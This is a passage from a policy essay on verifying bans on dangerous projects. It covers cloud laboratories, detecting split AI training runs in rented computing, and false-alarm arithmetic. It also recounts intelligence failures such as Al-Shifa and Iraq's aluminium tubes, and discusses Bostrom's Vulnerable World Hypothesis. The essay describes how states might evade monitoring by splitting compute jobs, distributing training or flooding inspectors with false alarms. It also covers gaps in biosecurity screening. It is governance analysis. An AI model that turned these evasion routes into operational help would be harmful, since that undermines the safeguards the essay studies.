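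Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, perhaps with someone from the interviewee's country present to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests adding lie detectors, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, and a government could train its staff to pass the tests. A less intrusive option is to have at least five employees from different parts of a company regularly sign statements that they know of no banned research. To cheat, the company would then have to deceive those employees or persuade them to lie.

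Tracking employment could help find undeclared projects. Intelligence agencies might notice a cluster of hires in financial records, or several specialists leaving well-known companies for jobs they will not describe. But AI researchers change jobs often. If officials were following 30,000 people and one in ten moved each year, they would have 3,000 moves to explain, most of them to start-ups, universities or rival companies.

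Publications are a poor guide to secret AI projects because AI companies already withhold so much. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training compute, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers for six months. Both companies were openly selling AI products and had obvious commercial reasons for secrecy. Flerov could infer something from the silence of fission physicists because they had published freely until then. If a company already publishes little, its researchers can join a secret project without any visible change in its publications.

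Travel limits are just as ambiguous. American news organisations reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had given up their passports. A government might impose such rules to hide a secret weapons project, to protect trade secrets, or because it thought the United States might detain its executives. DeepSeek was still publishing its methods and giving away its models at the time, which fits the last two explanations better.

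Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time an international agreement takes effect. A project could then employ fewer people who might talk. Governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to watching AI systems closely than to watching people. But they could watch only the systems they knew about, and smaller models can run on ordinary consumer hardware.

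## Rented laboratories and rented computing

A project can do without its own building, equipment and most of its staff by paying other companies to do the work. It may then need only an office and a laptop, which would not stand out in satellite images or electricity records. Much of the evidence moves to the supplier, which still has detectable buildings and equipment and usually keeps records of who ordered the work and what the machines did. Whether monitors can use this evidence depends on how well the supplier understands its records and who else may see them.

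### Inside a cloud laboratory

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for paying customers, who order them remotely. The first ones opened in the United States and Britain, followed by others in China, Canada and Singapore, according to *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025). The Guardian describes one, run by the company Strateos, where magnetic conveyor belts carry samples to workstations and robot arms load them. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* puts the number of commercial ones at only a handful and warns biosecurity experts against exaggerating the danger.

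Brockmann and colleagues describe how customers order an experiment. A new customer creates a profile with personal and payment details and the name of a company or university. The customer then plans the experiment in the laboratory's software, which translates the plan into code for the machines. Some customers post their own samples, while others use materials the laboratory keeps in stock. The robots run the experiment, and the customer can often watch the data arrive and change the instructions. Afterwards, the customer downloads the results, and the laboratory sometimes ships a physical product too.

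A cloud laboratory's system records every action and all the data, which could greatly help investigators. Iraq removed records from its weapons sites before inspectors arrived, but a cloud laboratory's customer can't easily do the same because someone else holds the records.

The records show what the robots did, but not why the customer wanted it done. Brockmann and colleagues point out that many countries can punish an export violation only if they can prove intent. Intent is hard to prove when the only human contribution is some code and a few later adjustments.

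A cloud laboratory could also help with only part of a weapons project. Brockmann and colleagues think it could help with development and testing, but they think production on a military scale would almost certainly attract attention. Customers still need laboratory experience to set up an experiment well and foresee where it might fail. The robots cannot perform every technique, and nobody is there to notice a mistake early. These limits matter most to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and equipment but lacked skill.

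### What suppliers check

Some cloud laboratories screen the experiments that customers order, partly because articles have made them more aware of the risks. But screening is uneven, and Brockmann and colleagues found few warning signs that a company could use. An order involving a listed pathogen or toxin is an obvious warning sign, but work on a new agent may not produce any.

Providers can check the customer instead of judging the experiment. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) recommends this for AI tools that design proteins, because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. It proposes three tiers of customer identification, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. For cloud laboratories, Brockmann and colleagues question how well a company could verify a customer's address or university post. They expect such checks to hinder private groups more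 than states, which can order through real institutions.

Export controls cover some of the remaining gap. The Australia Group, an informal body with 43 participants, coordinates national controls on pathogens, toxins and related equipment. A customer who posts a listed pathogen to a laboratory abroad may need a licence, and so may a laboratory that ships one back. But when only data cross the border, customs officers have nothing to inspect, and governments disagree about whether letting a foreigner use software on a server counts as exporting it. The controls also generally exempt basic scientific research, and this exemption would cover many of the results.

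The most serious weakness is that each supplier may see only a harmless part of the work. Mathew notes in *OmnyraCloud* that a series of individually harmless steps can have a dangerous aim without involving any synthetic DNA, so DNA order screening would not catch it. Mathew built a prototype that examines the whole experimental plan. In an April 2026 hackathon report, Gault proposes a similar tool that also considers where materials came from and what waste the work would produce. Both are early prototypes, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than that it can be solved.

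Even a perfect tool of this kind could check only the orders that one laboratory received. DNA suppliers have the same problem, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists detecting split orders among the safeguards they need. Suppliers could pool their records, but those records describe unpublished research that customers pay them to keep private. So in biology, renting moves the evidence to the suppliers and scatters it among them, and a monitor may have to combine several companies' records before any look suspicious.

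### Contract research firms

Contract research organisations do laboratory work or clinical trials for other companies. The client agrees a plan with the firm, whose scientists carry it out and send back the results. According to Freethink's *Cloud labs are the “ghost kitchens” of science*, these firms still rely heavily on skilled people, whereas a cloud laboratory's customer can copy and paste an old experiment and run it again.

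Those skilled people are an advantage for monitoring because, unlike a robot arm, a scientist who handles the samples may wonder what they are for, and can refuse the work or report it. But the scientist may know as little about the client's wider plans as a cloud laboratory's operator does. Clients have ordinary commercial reasons for not explaining their plans. A drug company, for example, would not want a contractor to know which disease it hoped to treat next.

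The BIOSECURE Act, an American law, may make outsourced work easier to trace. It restricts federal contracts, grants and loans that involve biotechnology companies of concern. Outsourced Pharma (2026) advises firms to review their suppliers, including any subcontracted testing. American companies therefore have a reason to know who does their laboratory work, but the law gives laboratories no reason to find out what their customers intend.

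### AI systems that direct laboratories

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had connected its GPT-5 model to a cloud laboratory run by the American company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, the laboratory's robots mixed and incubated the ingredients and measured the results, and GPT-5 used those results to plan the next batch. The system ran 36,000 experiments in six months with little human intervention, according to R&D World, a trade publication. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the system cut the cost per gram by 40% from the best previous result and produced 27% more protein per litre.

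The protein, which glows green, was harmless, and improving a well-understood process is much easier than developing a new biological agent. Still, the project shows that an AI system can take over some of the planning and interpretation that customers of cloud laboratories have had to do themselves.

The system averaged about 200 experiments a day, too many for a person to review one by one, so screening at that pace would have to be largely automatic. But unless the customer used a downloaded model, both the company running the AI model and the company running the robots could now hold records of the work.

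### What a cloud company knows about its customers

Renting AI chips is far more common than renting a laboratory, and the supplier can infer more from it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run. A customer has to tell the cloud company how many chips it wants and for how long. The company also measures energy use, the traffic between servers, and the data entering and leaving the cluster. Some companies record how busy each chip is. Cloud companies do not normally look at a customer's code or data, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

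The booking alone puts a ceiling on the computation:

Maximum operations = number of chips × seconds rented × peak operations per second

A thousand H100s, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a 30-day rental. A foreign government estimating this total from outside would have to find the building, measure its cooling and guess the type of chip.

Renting can make large AI training easier to monitor, because a rented cluster is usually in a data centre that monitors already know about. This does not hold when a government controls the cloud company, because the company's records would then be no more trustworthy than the hospital documents that Iraq "recreated".

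Small rentals are much less informative. The bill for the single server needed to run a large open-weight model would look like those of many ordinary customers. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method for finding large training runs does not solve the problem of people removing the safeguards from a powerful open model.

### Adding up split jobs

Banks have to report large cash transactions, so money launderers sometimes split one into several small ones, a practice called structuring. Seferis and Fist use "compute structuring" to mean dividing or altering an AI computing job so that it escapes a rule based on its size. They propose a two-stage method for cloud companies to detect it.

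In the first stage, the company checks each job against thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. It classifies a job that exceeds all three as training. If a job exceeds only one or two, the company classifies it as possible training and examines it more closely. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first threshold at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in a former American reporting rule, so that the company notices the parts of a large run as well as the whole. They argue that a customer could not defeat this test by disguising a job, because the customer can add other activity to it but cannot remove the computing that training needs.

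The second stage adds together a customer's suspicious jobs, whether they run one after another or run at the same time and exchange data. The 1,000-chip rental above would fall well short of 10²⁶ operations, but 40 like it would exceed that number. The company would also check the customer's combined rate of computing to notice a large run before the total had built up.

Seferis and Fist want this to slow secret training, and do not claim it would make such training impossible. They want the training to take three years or more, by which time they expect other developers to be far ahead. That aim would make less sense under an agreement that stopped the best models from improving.

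The thresholds would also need to be revised regularly as compute requirements fell. If requirements fell threefold each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years to cover the same models.

Seferis and Fist argue from stated assumptions that the method would work, but they did not test it on real customers. The cloud jobs in the public records available for such a test do not resemble frontier training. The method also adds up each customer's jobs, so the company must know which accounts belong to the same customer. If a customer uses several companies, those companies would have to share what they know.

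### Customer identification and the law

Seferis and Fist say that cloud companies must already verify their customers' identities, but do not name a law that requires it. The companies hold details such as names, billing addresses, card numbers, internet addresses and times of access. A further proposal would require them to report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator, with code numbers in place of customers' names. Seferis and Fist say this happens only partly now. They think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

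*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes three rules that apply to AI developers. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, from October 2023 to January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. Neither the EU nor the California law requires companies that rent out chips to identify their customers, but those companies' bills would be a useful check on what developers report.

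### When training has no single site

Rahman found through modelling that developers could spread a large training run across many small sites at added cost, which weakens rules based only on site size. Rahman therefore recommends several countermeasures that do not depend on spotting a large building.

Chip tracking could help detect AI training scattered across many sites. Such training is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total, and a register that covered most of the world's chips would be hard to avoid. If chips also reported their locations, a sudden loss of reports from many of them would be a warning, though many chips already in use cannot report their locations.

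Financial records are also useful, because the hardware for such a project would cost from millions to billions of dollars, depending on its scale. Rahman thinks investigators could easily notice the largest purchases by private companies in market economies. They could also look for large purchases split into small ones, as they do in money-laundering cases. A government buying chips for itself would be harder to audit.

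Spreading the work across several sites also increases the number of people who could reveal it, because each site needs someone to install and repair the equipment. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests a similar scheme for unauthorised AI training. However, one country's rewards would have little effect on the staff of another government's secret project.

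Rahman's last proposal extends an existing one that would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman would also include clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because memory limits the size of the model that a site can train efficiently. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a secret run of 10²⁵ operations by about half. Ordinary research workstations and single AI servers would stay well below the limit.

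A registration rule helps only after somebody has found a cluster that small. Rahman notes that a regulator might be unable to prove that a small site belonged to a larger training run. If the law required registration, inspectors would only have to show that the cluster was over the limit and that its owner had not reported it.

### Why nobody rents centrifuges this way

Uranium enrichment has no comparable rental market, probably because a bomb-maker needs the material itself. A cloud laboratory can send its customer a data file, and a data centre can send model weights, but 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium has to leave the plant in a container. At an inspected plant, it would also have to appear in the material balance. The supplier could not mistake the order for a harmless one, since a detector on the pipe can measure the enrichment whatever purpose the customer claims.

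## False alarms when many sites are watched

A cloud company that screens its customers, or a government that monitors laboratories, is looking for a few illicit projects among many innocent ones, so even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a government monitors one million laboratories, ten of which are secretly working on weapons. Its test flags 99% of illicit laboratories and 1% of innocent ones. It will flag about 10 illicit laboratories and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one in a thousand flagged laboratories will be working on weapons.

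### Why the base rate matters

The chance that a flagged site is illicit depends on three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of monitored sites that are illicit. The test's sensitivity, s, is the share of illicit sites that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of innocent sites that it flags. Among N sites, there will be N × b × s true alarms and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives Bayes' rule:

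P(illicit if flagged) = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

N cancels out, so the result depends on b, the share of sites that are illicit, and not on the total number of sites. For the million laboratories, b is 0.00001 and about 0.1% of flagged sites are illicit. If a government monitors 1,000 large sites, one of which is illicit, b is 0.001 and about 9% of the sites flagged by the same test are illicit.

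Reducing false positives helps much more than catching the last few illicit sites. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch all ten illicit laboratories but still leave 10,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave 100 false alarms, and about 9% of all alarms would then be for illicit laboratories.

The figure of one million laboratories is only an illustration, because nobody has a reliable count of ordinary laboratories. Estimates for data centres are better, and Koopmanschap and Barten take theirs from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The last two columns show results for the same test, assuming that one site in each group is illicit.

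| Type of site | Estimated number | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | 3 to 13 | 7 to 23% |
| Data centres above 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | 100 to 300 | 0.3 to 1% |
| Ordinary commercial electricity customers | Millions | 10,000 per million | 0.01% or less |

Pilz and Heim give only a 70% chance that the true number in the first row lies within their range. They also think the range is probably too low, because their data missed some Chinese sites and some sites that companies run for their own use. The table assumes the same accuracy in every row, but real methods are less accurate for smaller sites, so its results for small sites are too optimistic.

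### Second and third tests

Monitors can test the flagged sites again by a different method. It is easiest to follow the effect with odds, which compare the chance that a site is illicit with the chance that it is innocent:

Odds after a test = odds before × s/f

If s is 99% and f is 1%, each positive result multiplies the odds by 99, provided the tests are independent, meaning that an innocent site that tests positive once is no more likely than any other innocent site to test positive on the next test.

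| Positive tests | Illicit laboratories still flagged | Innocent laboratories still flagged | Chance that a flagged laboratory is illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Each extra test also gives illicit laboratories another chance to pass. After three tests, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the ten has been wrongly cleared.

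Real tests are rarely independent, because whatever made an innocent site look suspicious in the first test is usually still there for the second. A vaccine plant may have large tanks, costly air filters and guards, and each could set off a different test. Suppose one in a hundred of the 10,000 falsely flagged laboratories has lasting features like these and is flagged by every test. About 100 innocent laboratories would still be flagged after the third test, and an alarm would be right 9% of the time instead of 91%.

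### BioWatch

The American air samplers mentioned earlier belong to BioWatch, a programme that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started in 2003 to detect biological attacks. About 600 collectors in more than 30 cities draw air through filters, which staff take to laboratories. Each laboratory first runs one DNA test for each of five agents. If one is positive, it tests for several other stretches of the same organism's DNA, and raises an alarm if those tests are also positive.

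GAO's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), an audit for Congress, counted 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, or about one a month. None was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. Some of the agents BioWatch tests for occur naturally in many parts of the United States, and the second round of tests cannot rule out a natural source because both rounds test for the same organism.

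The tests were very accurate by the usual standards. The National Academies reported that laboratories had analysed millions of samples, so fewer than one in 10,000 set off an alarm. But if nobody attacks, every alarm is false, however low the rate. DHS objects to the term "false positive" because the DNA really was on the filter. That is a fair defence of the laboratories, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a city is under attack. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that the alarms had led to tense discussions about whether to order emergency measures.

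It is also unclear how many real attacks BioWatch would detect. DHS officials told GAO that it could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that they had not shown this. DHS could not test the system by releasing live anthrax in a city, so it relied on harmless substitutes, laboratory chambers and computer models. GAO recommended that DHS find out what the existing system could do before paying to upgrade the programme, which then had an annual budget of nearly $87 million.

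### The Al-Shifa factory

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, Sudan, in response to the bombing of two American embassies in Africa. The US government said the factory was involved in making chemical weapons. Its physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA operative had collected near the site. A laboratory had reportedly found that the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reported that officials had released almost no details of the analysis.

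After the strike, Thomas Tullius, a chemist hired by the factory owner's lawyers, had several laboratories test samples from 13 places inside the site, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole factory. The laboratories found neither EMPTA nor the substance it breaks down into, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), a left-wing outlet critical of the strike. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, later reported that President Clinton and his advisers still stood by the soil sample, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support it.

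The error, if it was one, came from acting on a single positive result. The IAEA guards against this by using at least two laboratories. A second soil sample might have shown whether the first was contaminated or misread. ZNetwork's *The 25th Anniversary of a Shameful Act of US State Terrorism*, another strongly critical account, says the strike killed one employee, wounded eleven and destroyed the city's largest medicine factory, which employed more than 300 people.

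### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground reactor or plutonium plant at Kumchang-ri, north-west of its nuclear centre at Yongbyon. The crew that had built Yongbyon was also building this site, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The workers had dug out a huge amount of soil, and nearby dams and a pipeline could have been part of a cooling system. A South Korean opposition politician claimed that North Korea could soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year.

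All these clues had other possible explanations. Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department officer who had often visited North Korea, pointed out that the country puts many kinds of facility underground. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he urged the United States to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

North Korea first demanded $300 million for access. According to the Arms Control Association, it eventually let the Americans in and received 600,000 tons of food worth about the same, though the United States insisted that the aid was purely humanitarian. In May 1999, 14 Americans spent three days at the site. They measured and filmed the tunnels, which were mostly bare rock, and saw no sign that anyone had installed equipment there.

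The empty tunnels proved little, because a nuclear plant at that stage of construction would also have been empty. The State Department's spokesman acknowledged this, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). American experts learned more from the tunnels' size and layout, which they judged unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for a plant to extract plutonium, according to FAS's *Kumchangni*. But they thought the site could hold such a facility after substantial changes. The official verdict was that the site did not break North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States "at present". A second visit a year later found the tunnels unchanged and still empty.

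The inspection probably ended a false alarm, but it covered only one site. Within a few years, North Korea had put up the main building of its apparent enrichment plant at Kangson.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and already had biological weapons. Both judgements were wrong, and they helped make the case for the invasion of March 2003. A presidential commission, the WMD Commission, reviewed the failure in detail in its *Case Study*.

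The main nuclear evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear experts, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for 81-millimetre rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the US Army's experts on conventional weapons told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident.

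By Bayes' rule, a clue should raise suspicion only if it is more likely to appear when the suspicion is true than when it is false. The commission found that analysts had concentrated on whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges, which is only half of the comparison. They gave too little weight to how well the rocket explanation fitted. UNSCOM had made the full comparison in 1995, when it checked how much growth medium Iraq's hospitals used.

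Analysts also treated evidence against their theory as support for it. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely "cover story". Iraq would have said the same whether it was lying or not, so the denial should have counted for almost nothing. The CIA partly blamed its lack of information on Iraq's skill at hiding things. But finding a centrifuge workshop would have made the theory more likely, so searching and not finding one should have made it at least slightly less likely. The commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

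The Iraq Survey Group later found that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, though some details still did not fit. Iraq had accepted lower-quality domestically made tubes while trying to buy very precise ones abroad. The group attributed this largely to bureaucracy and engineers' fear of their superiors. A clue can therefore look odd even when the innocent explanation is right.

The analysts were suspicious in 2002 because they had learned after the 1991 war that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than they had thought, and they understandably worried about being surprised again. A lower threshold for raising an alarm reduces the risk of missing a programme but increases the risk of a false alarm.

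### Curveball

Nearly all the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from the exile known as Curveball. The commission found that Defense Department officials had failed to check his reliability, and that CIA analysts relied on him too much because his story matched what they already believed. It also noted that repeated reports to the president on one subject could look like growing confirmation even when they all came from one source. A calculation using Bayes' rule should count repeated reports from one fabricator as a single test.

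Withdrawing bad information was also difficult. The Defense Intelligence Agency already knew that another source was a fabricator, but the source's information still contributed to the October 2002 estimate and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech at the UN. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, a CIA officer told the commission of phoning the agency's director, George Tenet, before the speech to warn him about Curveball, but Tenet did not recall the warning.

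The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out that the commission's report also describes how the CIA removed two analysts from their posts for "causing waves" about Curveball. One of them had reported doubts from Iraq after the invasion, so punishing that analyst cannot explain the original mistake, but it could have discouraged others from correcting it.

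### Why no search can prove absence

Suppose that p is the chance, before a search, that a hidden site exists, and d is the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a site exists is:

P(hidden site if none found) = p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

If there is a 50% chance that a secret site exists, and a search would have a 90% chance of finding it, then finding nothing lowers the chance that the site exists to about 9%. If the search would have a 99% chance of finding it, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. The chance reaches zero only if searchers check every place that could hold the site with a method that never fails. Searchers also have to estimate how likely they are to find a site, and they know least about this when the other side is good at hiding.

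Random visits raise d slowly. If ten of a million laboratories were illicit, inspectors would have to visit about 259,000 to have a 95% chance of visiting at least one of the ten, and they would also have to recognise it as illicit.

Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a data centre disguised as an ordinary building may still use an odd amount of electricity. If satellites and electricity records each missed 30% of sites independently, together they would miss only 9%. But an underground site with its own generators could escape both.

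Inspectors therefore reach a more limited conclusion. In countries that apply the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use if it finds no diversion and no indication of undeclared material or activities. Elsewhere, its conclusion usually covers only declared material. UNSCOM asked Iraq for a "substantiated material balance" of its biological weapons from production to destruction, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official review of the war. A state can try to provide such an account, but it cannot show inspectors every place where something might be hidden.

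Gaps in a country's account of its weapons can also cause false alarms. Iraq destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and could not fully document what had happened to them. American analysts took these gaps as one reason to think that Iraq still had some of its old stocks.

### How a cheat could use false alarms

Too many alarms can keep inspectors from reaching the sites they most want to find. In 1995, UNSCOM's biological team worked at a pace of about 300 visits a year. At that pace, inspectors would need about 33 years to visit the roughly 10,000 flagged laboratories in the main example. If they chose among them at random, an illicit laboratory that the test had correctly flagged would have about a 3% chance of a visit in any one year.

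Monitors might respond by making the test less sensitive. Suppose this cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, but the test caught only 70% of illicit laboratories. False alarms would fall from about 10,000 to 1,000, but three of the ten illicit laboratories would no longer be flagged. A cheat who learned the new threshold could also try to stay just below it.

A state could add to the overload by digging empty tunnels, ordering suspicious equipment for ordinary factories or sending inspectors false tips. It can also gain from a false alarm, as North Korea did when it received food over the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, though there is no good evidence that it dug them as a decoy. After several inspections that found nothing, officials might hesitate to demand another, especially if the state had used the earlier ones to embarrass them.

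Good information from other sources can reduce the overload by narrowing the list of sites before testing. At UNSCOM's 79 monitored biological sites, five of which had played a significant part in Iraq's weapons programme, an alarm from the test in the main example would have been right about 87% of the time. But UNSCOM could draw up such a list only after years of inspections and admissions by Iraq. A false tip like Curveball's could also send inspectors to the wrong places.

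## How far monitoring must reach as projects shrink

UNSCOM could list 79 biological sites because a weapons plant needed tanks, growth media and staff. If one person could do as much harm with ordinary equipment, inspectors could not make such a list, and a government that wanted to stop every attempt would have to watch people instead of sites. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning to its extreme.

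### Bostrom's case for watching nearly everyone

Fissile material is hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with only glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery, and a sudden ban on physics research would prompt people to guess at the reason. Governments could ban glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In the optimistic version, the survivors give up glass and electricity and live with informants, police raids and constant monitoring.

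Bostrom's argument comes down to four premises:

1. Some future technology may let one person or a small group cause destruction on a huge scale.
2. Among billions of people, somebody would use it, even at the cost of their own life.
3. The preparations may need so little space and such common materials that ordinary monitoring would miss them.
4. Only watching nearly everyone would then stop every attempt.

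Bostrom uses "destruction on a huge scale" to mean harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The easier an attack is, the less harm each one has to do to reach that level. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. But he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same team could make a disease that would kill billions after a single release.

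To show what prevention might require, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. The name is deliberately Orwellian. AI software would analyse the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output if it cost about $140 a year per person.

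Bostrom doesn't recommend building it. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He argues that the possibility that it is true is one reason to strengthen both surveillance and global government, since the pandemic could start in a single country that refused to watch its citizens. He leaves open whether this outweighs the dangers, such as helping a despot crush a rebellion. For now he suggests narrower measures, including background checks in some laboratories and buying DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone own a synthesiser.

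He calls mass surveillance necessary only under certain conditions, though some critics have read him as simply calling for it. A reader who commented on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay about the paper, replied that he calls it necessary only if one malicious act could start a pandemic that would kill billions. This is slightly too narrow, because the paper's abstract applies the claim to any invention that gives individuals this much destructive power.

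### Objections to the premises

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking or anything similar. This is a good objection to the claim that the danger is already growing, and Aum Shinrikyo's failures with germs support it. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument, which requires only one bad discovery. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a long run of harmless balls does not prove that the rest are harmless. Nielsen (2023) calls such discoveries "recipes for ruin" and treats whether they exist as a separate question from worries about superintelligent AI.

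Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, but the figure is a guess. Aum and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so the desire certainly exists, but few people have had both the desire and the ability.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 5 to 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. If the number needed could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, with each power equally likely, then halving the number of attackers covers about 0.3 of one power (log₁₀ 2), or 7.5% of the range. There is therefore about a 7.5% chance that the number needed falls between the old and new totals, in which case the reduction would prevent the catastrophe.

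Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the number of willing attackers isn't fixed and that totalitarian rule may increase it, so a surveillance state could create some of the people it was meant to stop. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. Fiction is weak evidence of how often this happens. Bostrom's arithmetic also applies to increases, so even doubling the number of attackers would raise the risk by only a similar 7.5% of the range.

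Whether a project can become small enough to hide depends on the technology. Biology comes closest to Bostrom's scenario, because enriching uranium and training a frontier AI model still take scarce materials or machines. But the biological projects small enough to escape notice, such as the one behind the anthrax letters, have so far done limited damage.

The strongest objections are to the premise that only universal surveillance would work. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Brewer, 2022) opposes worldwide surveillance as things stand, partly because it makes a totalitarian regime more likely, including one that nobody could ever remove. Hanson warns that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that a policy designed for an extreme and unlikely case may work badly the rest of the time.

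Bostrom replies that a surveillance system would take years to build, but warning of an attack might come only days or hours ahead. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, with several independent bodies having to agree before anyone could use it. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

The tags might also fail because nearly all their alarms would be false. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Even that ratio would require software that wrongly flagged at most one innocent person in 10,000, and judging intentions from video is much harder than testing an air filter for anthrax.

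### Protection without finding the project

Governments have other ways to reduce the danger, but each suits some technologies better than others.

| Protection | Uranium enrichment | Frontier AI | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of inputs | Strong, because every bomb needs fissile material | Strong for large training runs, weak for running published models | Partial, mainly through DNA screening |
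| Defences that limit harm | Weak | Depends on the attack | Useful against many agents |
| Restricted access to AI models | Little effect | Strong until someone publishes or steals the weights | May deny some help to beginners |
| Deterrence and attribution | Fairly strong against states | Depends on detecting the breach | Weak against lone attackers |

Controlling inputs fails in Bostrom's story because glass and batteries are everywhere. Real uranium is easier to control, and Bostrom wants to keep it that way. He names laser enrichment as research that scientists should avoid, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. This is part of his proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Ćirković would go further and map possible technologies in advance, so that governments knew which lines of research led to dangerous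 ones. He doesn't provide a map, and a detailed one might also help an attacker.

Defences have a great advantage over monitoring because they can work without anyone knowing who the attackers are or where they worked. Bostrom favours better outbreak monitoring, public health services and air filters. Cleaner indoor air would protect people against many airborne germs, including ones nobody predicted, whereas a vaccine usually has to match the disease. He thinks there may never be an affordable protection against nuclear explosions. A software patch can stop an AI cyberattack but not other kinds of AI misuse.

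Restricting access to an AI model lets its developer refuse dangerous requests and keep records of who made them. This protection lasts only while the developer controls every copy. Restricting access would do little to stop uranium enrichment, where the main obstacles are machines and material.

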